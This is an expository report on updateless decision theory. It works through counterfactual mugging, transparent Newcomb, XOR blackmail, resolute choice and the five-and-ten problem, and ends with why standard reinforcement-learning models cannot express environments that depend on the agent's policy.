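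The following example is made up for this report. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 twice. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent's policy is to pay both times.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay both times | −$200 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Pay only the first time | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Pay only the second time | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |
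| Refuse both times | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to pay both times. But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent refuses the first request. If it still compares all four policies, it will choose paying both times and so pay when Omega asks again. It will then have paid only the second time, a policy worth −$50. If it compares only the two policies compatible with its refusal, paying the second time is worth −$50 and refusing again is worth $0, so it refuses.

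The table defines policies as functions of observation strings, so "pay the second time" applies whatever the agent did the first time. If we define policies on full histories instead, there are eight. Two of them tie at $400 but differ in what the agent does after a refusal. The agent therefore has no answer in that case unless we apply the limit, which makes it refuse again.

Limiting the choice to policies compatible with the agent's earlier refusal keeps the tails world in the calculation, whereas updating on heads removes it. Suppose Omega would also give $300 on tails to an agent whose policy is to refuse the first request and pay the second. For an agent that has refused once, paying the second request is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $300 = $100 ex ante, so the agent should pay. An agent that had updated on heads would count only the $100 loss.

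The limit is justified only if the agent's past actions came from its present policy. Suppose its policy was to pay both times, but it pressed the wrong button at the first request, and Omega predicts from the agent's policy, ignoring slips. On tails, Omega would still have given it $1,000. Keeping to the policy is then worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, while a policy of refusing the second request is worth $0. This agent should pay, although it has the same record as an agent whose policy was to refuse.

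An agent may also be unsure whether it has lapsed. Barnett discusses a case due to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which a woman may buy a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. If she filled in a form last year, she gets $100 off. The best plan was to fill in the form and then join, for a gain of $50. She can't remember whether she filled it in, and she gives this a probability of p. If she simply carries out her part of the best plan, she will join however small p is. But joining without the discount loses her $50, so the value of joining is

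p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50,

and she should join only if p is at least one half.

Barnett defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory and has to explain why it doesn't recommend that the agent join regardless. Barnett counts two policies as different only if they differ about the act she is deciding on now. Whether she filled in the form is then a fact about the world, with probability p, rather than part of her choice. Barnett considers the objection that this is ad hoc, since her policy could include the form too, and replies that if it did, and she was certain of acting on her policy, she couldn't be unsure whether she had filled in the form. If she remembers whether she filled it in, p is 0 or 1, and Barnett's calculation agrees with choosing the best policy compatible with her past.

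## Whether to keep to a policy once the actual history is known

Suppose an agent has no lapse to make up for and no doubt about its past. In counterfactual mugging, it has just seen the coin land heads, and paying Omega $100 will bring it nothing in return. The argument that it should pay anyway has three premises:

1. Paying is part of the policy that was best ex ante.
2. The agent wants the same things now as it did then.
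3. A rational agent carries out its best plan unless what it wants has changed.

A policy is best ex ante only relative to a prior. An agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed never gave heads and tails even odds, so it has to reconstruct a prior that does. Causal and evidential agents need only their present beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and a bad prior can give it a bad policy.

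An agent that keeps to the best policy can still use evidence, as in Dai's example of the urn. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent would pay $10 on heads to get $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every bias initially equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose that after seeing them, it estimates a 95% probability of heads. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after exactly those tosses, a policy of paying after them is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. In general, it should pay if its estimate for heads is below 10/11. But suppose Omega instead gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, counting all the practice tosses it might have seen. Then the agent should pay regardless of which practice tosses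 it sees.

An agent might care only about what happens in the real world and use the coin's result to identify that world. This possibility casts doubt on the premise that the agent's wants are unchanged, which otherwise seems safe because seeing heads is not like hearing the sirens. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, allows for such an agent. If it regards the coin's result as part of what it cares about, it can refuse to pay without being inconsistent, though Demski doesn't consider this idea fully worked out.

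Most of the dispute is about whether a rational agent carries out its best plan. Someone who thinks a rational act is the best one given what the agent now knows will deny that it always does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory preceded UDT, answers in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless mind never accepted that principle of rational choice. It therefore doesn't need to avoid information to stay dynamically consistent.

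Supporters of keeping to the policy usually argue from results, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic, restates their inference, agents that keep to the policy fare better, so we should regard their choice as rational. But who fares better depends on which agents we compare. Among agents that have seen heads, those that refuse to pay are $100 richer than those that pay. Those that pay do better only if we average over both results of the coin toss, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that.

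### The best policy and the best act

The two sides may be answering different questions. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, "is not playing the same game" as causal and evidential decision theory, so it is odd to treat them as rivals. MacAskill proposes applying causal decision theory separately to acts, dispositions, rules and so on. The best disposition may then be to pay Omega, even though the best act is to refuse.

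Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* similarly distinguishes theories of the best actions, the best policies, and the best agents. He says a theory of the best agent might recommend rewiring a person's whole brain, which is little use to someone who has to decide with the brain they already have. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he is fairly convinced that FDT is right within its domain of environments that may read the agent's policy. But he thinks it outperforms causal decision theory on very few problems unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly.

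MacAskill devised a case that shows how much the two answers can differ. In Schmied's version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up, and the left one holds a real bomb, which would burn her to death. Omega, now long dead, put the real bomb there if it predicted that she would take the right box on seeing it, and otherwise left the box empty. Omega's predictions fail once in 10²⁴ cases.

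Let c be how bad the cleaning is for her and D how bad it is to burn to death. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees the bomb, her expected loss is D/10²⁴. If her policy is to take the right box, she will almost certainly have to clean, so her expected loss is very nearly c. Judged in advance, the first policy is better unless death is at least about 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning. But once she sees the bomb, her loss is D if she takes the left box and c if she takes the right one.

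Many people think it absurd to take the left box. They can explain that it was good to have a policy of taking it, but that the act itself is terrible. This distinction between policies and acts doesn't settle which box the agent should take, because her policy already includes an instruction for this moment, and she can't follow both that instruction and the advice to choose the best act.

Demski rejects the division for a related reason. He argues that an agent is a large collection of decisions that fit together to serve a shared purpose, much as an animal's teeth suit its diet, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. A theory that advises each moment separately can do that by recommending a contract before the coin lands and a way out of it afterwards. This is a reason to judge the decisions together, but it will persuade only people who think such conflict is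 a fault in the advice. A causal decision theorist can reply that the conflict is a misfortune caused by predictors.

### Resolute choice and risks already borne

Philosophers and economists debated this question before anyone proposed UDT. In 1990, Edward McClennen distinguished two ways of handling a plan that one expects to dislike later. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do and plans around it, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was her plan.

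McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards because they don't pay to bind themselves with ropes or contracts. The causal agent that spent $300,000 to make itself take one box in Newcomb's problem was a sophisticated chooser. A resolute agent would have taken one box and kept the $300,000. One objection is that once the boxes are filled, a resolute agent has the same reason as anyone else to take both. McClennen answered that adopting the plan changes what it is rational to do, but his critics deny this.

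Resolute choice doesn't quite apply to counterfactual mugging, because the agent had no plan before the coin landed. Under Christopher Meacham's rule, which does cover this case, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. The agent should then follow the plan that would have been best, even if it never thought of that plan.

The economist Mark Machina reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in 1989. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. One child wins the toss, and the other asks for another toss, pointing out that their mother prefers tossing to giving the treat away. If she considers only what lies ahead, she has to agree, both now and after every later toss. Machina thought she could refuse because the losing child has already had a chance,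 and a risk that someone has borne can still matter even when the possible outcome did not happen.

One could instead say that "the child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "the child gets the treat without one". The mother can then look only ahead and still refuse, because she cares about fairness. Nesov's agent cares only about money, so to justify its payment in the same way, we would have to add a preference for having been the sort of agent that pays.

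### When a choice depends on the larger tree

We can generalize from what Machina's mother does. Partway through a decision tree, an agent can consult its plan for the whole tree or consider only the part ahead. Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, call a way of choosing factual if both methods always give the same answer, and counterfactual otherwise.

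In their simplest example of a counterfactual rule, the agent may take Z at once, or pass it up and then choose between X and Y. The payoffs depend on whether an event A occurs, but the example doesn't involve any probabilities.

| Option | A occurs | A doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 |
| Y | −2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent rejects an option only if another is better whatever happens. At the start, Z is better than X whatever happens, so the agent rejects X and the acceptable plans are Z and Y. If the agent passes up Z and then considers only the options that remain, it has no reason to reject X, since X is better than Y if A occurs. Whether X is acceptable therefore depends on Z, even though Z is no longer available.

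Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule for choosing whole plans is factual exactly when it meets three conditions:

- If two options pay the same in every case that is still possible, the rule accepts both or neither.
- The rule ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and accepts those at the top.
- If two plans differ only in one branch and share the same payoffs elsewhere, the shared payoffs don't affect which is better.

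Maximizing expected utility meets all three. Judging options by their worst case can fail the last one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a player who judges bets by their lowest possible expected value wins $90 if it is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so and bets on red or black, winning $90 if she is right. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth $60 whatever the mixture, while planning to bet on red may be worth as little as $30. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates on this for each possible mixture, red is still worth at least $30, but there may be no black balls, so black may be worth nothing and she switches to red. She would keep to her plan only if she still counted what she would have won with a yellow ball.

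*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, a later paper by Huntley and Troffaes (2011), shows that this kind of independence from the larger tree holds exactly when choosing a whole plan at the start has the same solutions as choosing at each point. Folding back can work without this independence. The rule in the example with X, Y and Z is counterfactual, but folding back still finds the plans that are acceptable under it.

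These theorems concern trees in which each path has its own payoff, so what the agent receives after tails can't depend on what it would have done after heads. They therefore don't show that an agent maximizing expected utility can always forget the rest of the tree and refuse Omega. We could add Omega's prediction to the tree as another chance event, but its probability would then be the same for every policy, and the agent would have no reason to pay.

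### Agents that would pay to bind themselves

An agent that expects to update on heads, and knows it will then refuse to pay Omega, should be willing to pay up to $4,950 before the toss for a device that forces it to pay Omega. An updateless agent would pay Omega anyway, so it has no use for the device.

This gives the updating agent a reason to change itself, but it doesn't yet show that an agent without the device should act as if it had one. If someone rewarded you for taking a pill that made you irrational, it might be worth taking, but your later acts would still be irrational. Demski and colleagues rely on a stronger principle, that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. Causal decision theory fails this standard in Newcomb's problem. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the standard as severe and useful for weeding out theories, provided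 one accepts that it is an important requirement, but a causal decision theorist need not accept this.

The question also matters in practice, because a designer who gives an AI system safeguards would like to know that the system won't want to remove them. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Earlier work mostly dealt with agents that act on proofs, though *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* looked for conditions under which an expected utility maximizer would tile.

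### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. Some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they force it to respond in a given way to certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Demski and colleagues assume that one can always replace a policy's self-modifying actions with these counterparts, write in the forced responses directly, and get a single policy that behaves the same way.

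The theorem for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, also assumes that policies that behave the same way have the same expected utility. This excludes environments that punish agents merely for how they think. Given this assumption, for every self-modifying policy there is an equally good one that behaves the same way without modifying anything, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

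The authors don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. They want a result in which the agent can't predict exactly what it will do later. That led them to UDT1, which chooses one response at a time.

UDT1 can have a good reason to modify itself because it has trouble coordinating its own responses. Suppose a UDT1 agent gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing otherwise. Between the presses, someone erases its memory of the first press and tells it that the next press will be its second. If it expects to press red the second time, it will press red now. But if it could press green now and also force itself to press green later, it would get $10.

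A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it on its own. Under this assumption, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues think this assumes too much of what they wanted to explain, since the agent trusts itself only because they have ruled out its mistakes.

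Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT1 from five other assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify while already having the new response |
| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent's other response is the one from the best pair of responses, the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair |
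| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, but needn't know what it will do |

The agent might consider forcing itself to respond a certain way to a later observation. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to force that response now and giving it later anyway. Pretending now and responding that way later is a pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. The last three assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it chooses well now and leaves its later choice alone, so it has nothing to gain from forcing the response.

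An appendix proves the same conclusion from different versions of the faith and coordination assumptions. In this proof, the agent is certain that learning one of its responses wouldn't change which response is best elsewhere.

The agent in the main theorem doesn't know its later action, as intended, but it must either know how good that action will be or overestimate it. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do consistently. Self-modification is severely limited, since the agent can't rewrite many responses at once and its modifications must always succeed.

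Fairness is also open to doubt. A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* suspects that an updateless evidential agent might choose a successor unlike itself, because choosing a successor is a different decision from the one the successor will face. The two decisions could be evidence for different things, such as what other agents will do. If so, modifying itself would not have the same value for the agent as pretending to modify itself while having the new response, and the theorem would not apply.

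### Commitment to one's past self

Schmied suggests that people who find UDT absurd might accept its recommendations if they were described differently. Nearly everyone agrees that it can be useful to commit oneself in advance. For example, if a blackmailer will threaten only those he expects to pay, it is better to have made oneself unable to pay. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now, to do from then on whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will act like a follower of FDT, but she can regard this as loyalty to her past self and needn't claim that it is rational to take the box with the bomb.

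This reading explains why paying can seem both right and foolish, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that she is changing the past. It also covers situations the agent never foresaw, because she works out each time what she would have wanted to commit to. Schmied grants that whether a person could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb is a question about psychology.

Wei Dai objected in a comment on the essay that it gives up the word "rational" too soon. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which one should always do what is rational and never needs to force one's future self to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one about decisions and one about commitments. Schmied doesn't hold the commitment view and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.

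The two views also differ about an agent that never made any commitment. Suppose it first hears of the general commitment after the coin has landed heads. Making a commitment that covers this toss would cost it $100 and bring it nothing, so it has no ordinary reason to make it. It could commit itself for future cases only and keep its money, but UDT requires it to pay.

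## Situations that exist only if the agent would act a certain way

When Omega asks Nesov's agent to pay, a coin toss has already ruled out the history in which the agent's willingness to pay would be rewarded. An agent can also rule out histories through what it has done or would do.

A chance event rules out the histories in which it turns out differently. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a coin that lands heads rules out the histories in which it lands tails. An agent's action also rules out every history in which the agent does something else at that point, so when the street vendor buys a forecast, the histories in which the vendor doesn't buy it are ruled out.

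A policy can prevent a history from arising even though the two are compatible. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would look into Newcomb's opaque box and then take both boxes never sees the million. The history in which it looks and sees the million is still compatible with its policy, because looking is its only action so far. That history fails to arise because of what the agent would do on seeing the million, rather than because of a chance event.

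In an ordinary environment, each observation depends only on what came before it, so a history h is equally likely under every policy in Π(h), whatever those policies prescribe after h. In a policy-dependent environment, observations can depend on the agent's whole policy, so h can have different probabilities under two policies that agree on every action in h and differ only in what they prescribe next.

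### Transparent boxes

The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is due to Gary Drescher, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss it at length. Box A holds $1,000, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take B alone on seeing it full. The agent may see box B full or empty and has two actions in each case, so it has four policies. If the predictor is perfect, they lead to these results:

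| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take B only | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take B only | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

No policy earns $1,001,000, because the predictor leaves box B empty under the two policies that prescribe taking both boxes on seeing the million.

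With a perfect predictor, the two best policies earn the same amount, because they differ only in what the agent would do on seeing B empty, which never happens under either policy. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million finds B empty 1% of the time. Taking both boxes in those cases adds $10 to its average payoff, bringing it to the $990,010 in MacDermott and colleagues' example. The two policies of taking both boxes when B is full average $10,010 and $11,000.

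Under Drescher's rule, whether the predictor fills box B depends only on what the agent would do on seeing it full, which every policy specifies. This avoids two problems that would arise if she tried to fill the box exactly when the agent will in fact take only that box. If the agent would take B alone when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either prediction would come true, so she could choose which to make. If the agent would do the reverse, neither prediction could come true. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty for any predictor that reveals its prediction. If an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, the predictor must be wrong or keep quiet. If the agent does as predicted, the predictor can control it by choosing what to tell it.

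Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is equivalent to one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a ride if it will pay her $1,000 when they reach the city. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Subtracting these costs from $1,001,000 gives $990,010 and $11,000, the same values as for the boxes.

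Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because of how people tell the stories. Death in the desert is vivid in the story about the driver, while the money left behind is vivid in the story about the boxes. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

### A letter about termites

An agent's policy can also change what an observation means. Soares and Fallenstein showed this with a story about a program that trades stocks, and later writers retold it with termites under the name "XOR blackmail". (XOR is the logical operation "exactly one of these is true".) In the version that Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour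 is true. He also predicts what she would do if she received a letter from him saying that exactly one of the following is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay him.

He sends the letter only if what it says is true. *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* models the problem formally and sets the chance of termites at 1%. With a perfect predictor, the two policies compare as follows.

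| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990 on average. Termites are equally likely under both policies, so the only difference is that a payer loses $1,000 whenever she has no termites. Refusing is better however likely termites are and whatever damage they do, provided there is some chance that she has none.

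An evidential agent pays. Given that the letter has come, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so the agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses because paying won't remove any termites. An updateless agent also refuses, because that is the better policy. As Soares and Levinstein explain, paying changes only the circumstances in which the letter is sent.

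It is misleading to compare payers with refusers only among people who have received the letter. The payers in that group are much better off, because none of them has termites and all of the refusers do. But payers receive the letter in 99% of cases and refusers in only 1%, so the comparison leaves out the 99% of refusers whose houses are fine.

In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this problem blackmail, because that isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

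### Preventing a bad situation or enabling a good one

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case closer to ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once started, the program sends the agent a demand for $1,000, and only payment within a day can stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want the secret to come out, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

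Causal and evidential agents both pay when they receive the demand, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. If an agent's policy is to refuse, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts it.

Refusing the blackmailer and leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb both look like mistakes at the moment of choice. The agent that refuses is prepared to lose $1,000,000 to prevent a bad situation from arising, but it never loses anything if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor. The agent that takes only box B actually gives up $1,000 so that a good situation can arise, just as Parfit's hitchhiker has to pay the driver after every rescue.

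The two cases also differ in what happens after a false prediction. If the blackmailer wrongly expects the agent to pay, she starts the program, and the agent can prove her wrong by refusing. If Newcomb's predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, she leaves box B empty. The agent then never sees the million, so it has no chance to prove her wrong. This difference matters when an agent has to learn how a predictor responds to it.

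If the blackmailer is fallible, an agent that refuses will sometimes lose the $1,000,000. Suppose she always threatens agents that would pay, and also threatens a small fraction of those that would refuse. If that fraction is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. If it is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the agent should pay. An updateless agent facing the more accurate blackmailer refuses even when it receives the demand and knows that she has made a mistake.

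MacAskill's bomb case has the same structure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* defends taking the left box on the grounds that someone with this policy will almost never find a bomb there.

### Seeing what the policy rules out

Suppose a blackmailer predicts perfectly and makes demands only of agents who would pay. An agent whose policy is to refuse can then never receive a demand. The policy must still include an instruction for receiving one, since the instruction to refuse is what prevents the demand, but it is not obvious what an instruction for an impossible situation means.

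One answer is that a policy is a rule, and the predictor consults that rule. An engineer can work out what a fire alarm would do in a fire without starting one, and the blackmailer can likewise work out how the agent would respond to her demand without sending it. This is enough to calculate the value of a policy, because the formula uses only what would happen in each world under each policy.

Functional decision theory leads to a similar answer. Under this theory, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. If the procedure returned "refuse" in response to the demand, the blackmailer would have predicted this and sent no demand. So when the agent considers refusing, it imagines a situation in which the demand it has received was never sent.

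Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd, but reply that causal agents also imagine impossible things. When a causal agent asks what would happen if it acted differently, it imagines that a predictor it knows to be perfect has made a mistake. They think the two kinds of supposition differ in practice, because functional agents avoid blackmail and end up richer. A causal decision theorist who thinks that predictors reward irrational behaviour will not accept this as a reason to prefer functional decision theory.

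Treating the policy as a rule also doesn't settle what the agent should believe when the demand arrives. The agent must conclude that the predictor is imperfect, that its own policy isn't the one it thought it had, or that the demand isn't real.

If the blackmailer predicts the agent's choice by simulating the agent, the demand might not be real. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses by policy in a sense acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. On this view, the observation is possible because the simulated agent makes it.

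The possibility of being in a simulation can give even a causal agent a reason to take only box B. Suppose the agent sees the million, thinks it is the predictor's simulation with probability p, and cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, taking only box B makes the predictor fill the real box, which is worth about $1,000,000 to the real agent. If it is the real agent, taking only box B costs it $1,000. It should therefore leave the $1,000 if p is above about 0.1%. But this reasoning doesn't cover predictors that simulate no one, such as Parfit's driver, who only has to notice when someone is lying. It also doesn't apply to a simulated agent that cares only about itself, because that agent has no reason to help the real one.

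Jessica Taylor has proposed a different answer, which she calls policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, finds that it is program A, and turns left. If it then asks what would have happened had it turned right, it seems to be asking about a world in which A does something it can't do. Taylor says that if the robot had turned right, it would have had a different program, B, and read B. What the robot sees when it reads its code therefore depends on its whole policy, including what it does afterwards.

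An agent that refuses blackmail evaluates a policy of paying by imagining that it has a different program, one that pays, and that the blackmailer has predicted what that program would do. It doesn't have to imagine its own program giving the wrong answer.

One difficulty is that a robot with a different program would probably have a different past as well, since someone had to write program B and presumably had a reason. Suppose turning left has always given better results. A robot that turns right anyway may come from a very different world, and if some of those worlds happen to be rich, our robot might turn right only because it associates turning right with being lucky. We could instead imagine the smallest possible change, a program identical to A except for its answer in this situation. Taylor doesn't consider the theory fully worked out.

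### The five-and-ten problem

It might seem simpler for the agent to condition on each act and compare the results. But this can fail when the agent knows what it will do, even if nobody is predicting it. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then

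P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. An evidential agent that ignores acts with probability zero has only one option left, so it takes the $5, as it expected.

The same flaw can help an evidential agent in XOR blackmail. If the agent is already certain that it will refuse, it can't condition on paying, so it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, don't count this in evidential decision theory's favour, since someone has to work out the right answer first and convince the agent that it will give that answer.

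Giving every act a small probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes the agent and makes it take the other option, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, then whenever it takes the $100, a cosmic ray must have caused it. Conditional on taking the $100, the agent expects to lose $900, so it takes the $1. By the same reasoning, an agent that almost always takes the $100 would keep taking it.

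An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can make a similar mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof of how much it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill would bring more, it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof in the time available, it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

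To see why, let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
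5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.

So the proof of S exists, and the agent acts on it. The proof-based algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe avoids this problem because it never rejects a policy based on a proof that it would turn out badly.

Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily prevent this mistake. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the mistake when it reasons about that case. Demski and Garrabrant also consider making the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it would find out that a $10 bill is worth $10.

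When someone is predicting the agent, a random trial may not show what a policy would lead to. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell who would steal. If the agent's policy is to steal, it won't get the job. But it might get the job if it would steal only in a rare random trial, because the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing.

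People seem able to reason about what would follow from an impossible condition without knowing how they do it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example from computer science. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, much of the internet's encryption would fail. This claim would still seem sensible after someone had proved the condition false, although in formal logic anything follows from a falsehood.

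Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about the two bills. A person who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. The prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still expects to end up with less money if she takes the $5.

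## Why ordinary models of learning cannot express dependence on a policy

The agents discussed so far have known how a predictor would respond to each of their policies. A learning agent has to find this out from experience, but the usual models of learning cannot represent a response that depends on the agent's policy.

### The standard type of an environment

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the standard type, in which an environment μ gives each next observation e a probability μ(e | h, a) that depends only on the history h and the latest action a. If an agent follows a deterministic policy π, the probability of the history a₁e₁…aₜeₜ is

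μ(e₁ | a₁) × μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) × … × μ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

if the history is compatible with π, and 0 otherwise. The policy's only role in this formula is to decide which histories get a probability of zero.

Now take two policies that prescribe the same action after every history that either has some chance of reaching. They earn the same on average, for the following reasons:

1. Both begin at the empty history with probability 1.
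2. Suppose both reach a history h with the same probability. If that probability is zero, neither reaches any continuation of h. If it is above zero, both take the same action after h, and μ returns the same distribution, because the policy isn't one of its inputs. Both therefore reach each next history with the same probability.
3. By induction, every history has the same probability under both policies, so their expected utilities are equal.

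A policy's instructions for histories the agent never reaches therefore make no difference. Uncertainty about the environment doesn't change this. A Bayesian learner's prior over environments is equivalent to a single environment that averages their predictions, with weights that update as evidence comes in. This mixture has the same inputs as any other environment, so the proof applies to it too.

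The conclusion is false for the perfect blackmailer, who never threatens an agent that would refuse. If the model of an agent that refuses assigns zero probability to a demand, the proof implies that a policy of paying would be just as good as refusing. In fact, a policy of paying would bring a demand and cost the agent $1,000.

The transparent boxes don't fit the standard type either. The agent sees the boxes before it acts, so in an ordinary environment the probability x of seeing the million is the same for every policy. Always taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000x + $1,000(1 − x). Leaving the $1,000 only when the million is there is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x), which is never more than the first policy. But with a perfect predictor, the first policy earns $1,000 and the second earns $1,000,000, and no single value of x gives both results.

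### Adding the policy as an input

A policy-dependent environment also takes the policy as an input, so the probability of the next observation becomes ν(e | h, a, π). The proof then fails because ν can return different distributions for two policies that have agreed so far.

We could return to the standard type by treating the choice of a whole policy as one action and the total earnings as its result. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) considers this for a learner that repeatedly plays an opponent who reacts to its policy. The drawback is the number of policies to try, which was 2²⁰⁴⁶ for the doctor's ten days. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that in the worst case the earnings lost while learning must grow with the number of policies, even if the opponent reacts by a fixed rule and only to the learner's current policy.

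A learner in a policy-dependent environment also has trouble getting the right data, because it only observes what happens under its current policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose the cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving gets better results. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they may cut the cars off, making trips much longer and removing some of the safety benefit. The experiment had measured careful driving only while other drivers expected a mix of the two styles.

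The predictor may also react to an instruction that the agent never carries out, such as refusing the perfect blackmailer or taking both transparent boxes on seeing the million. The agent then can't learn from its own history what the opposite instruction would lead to.
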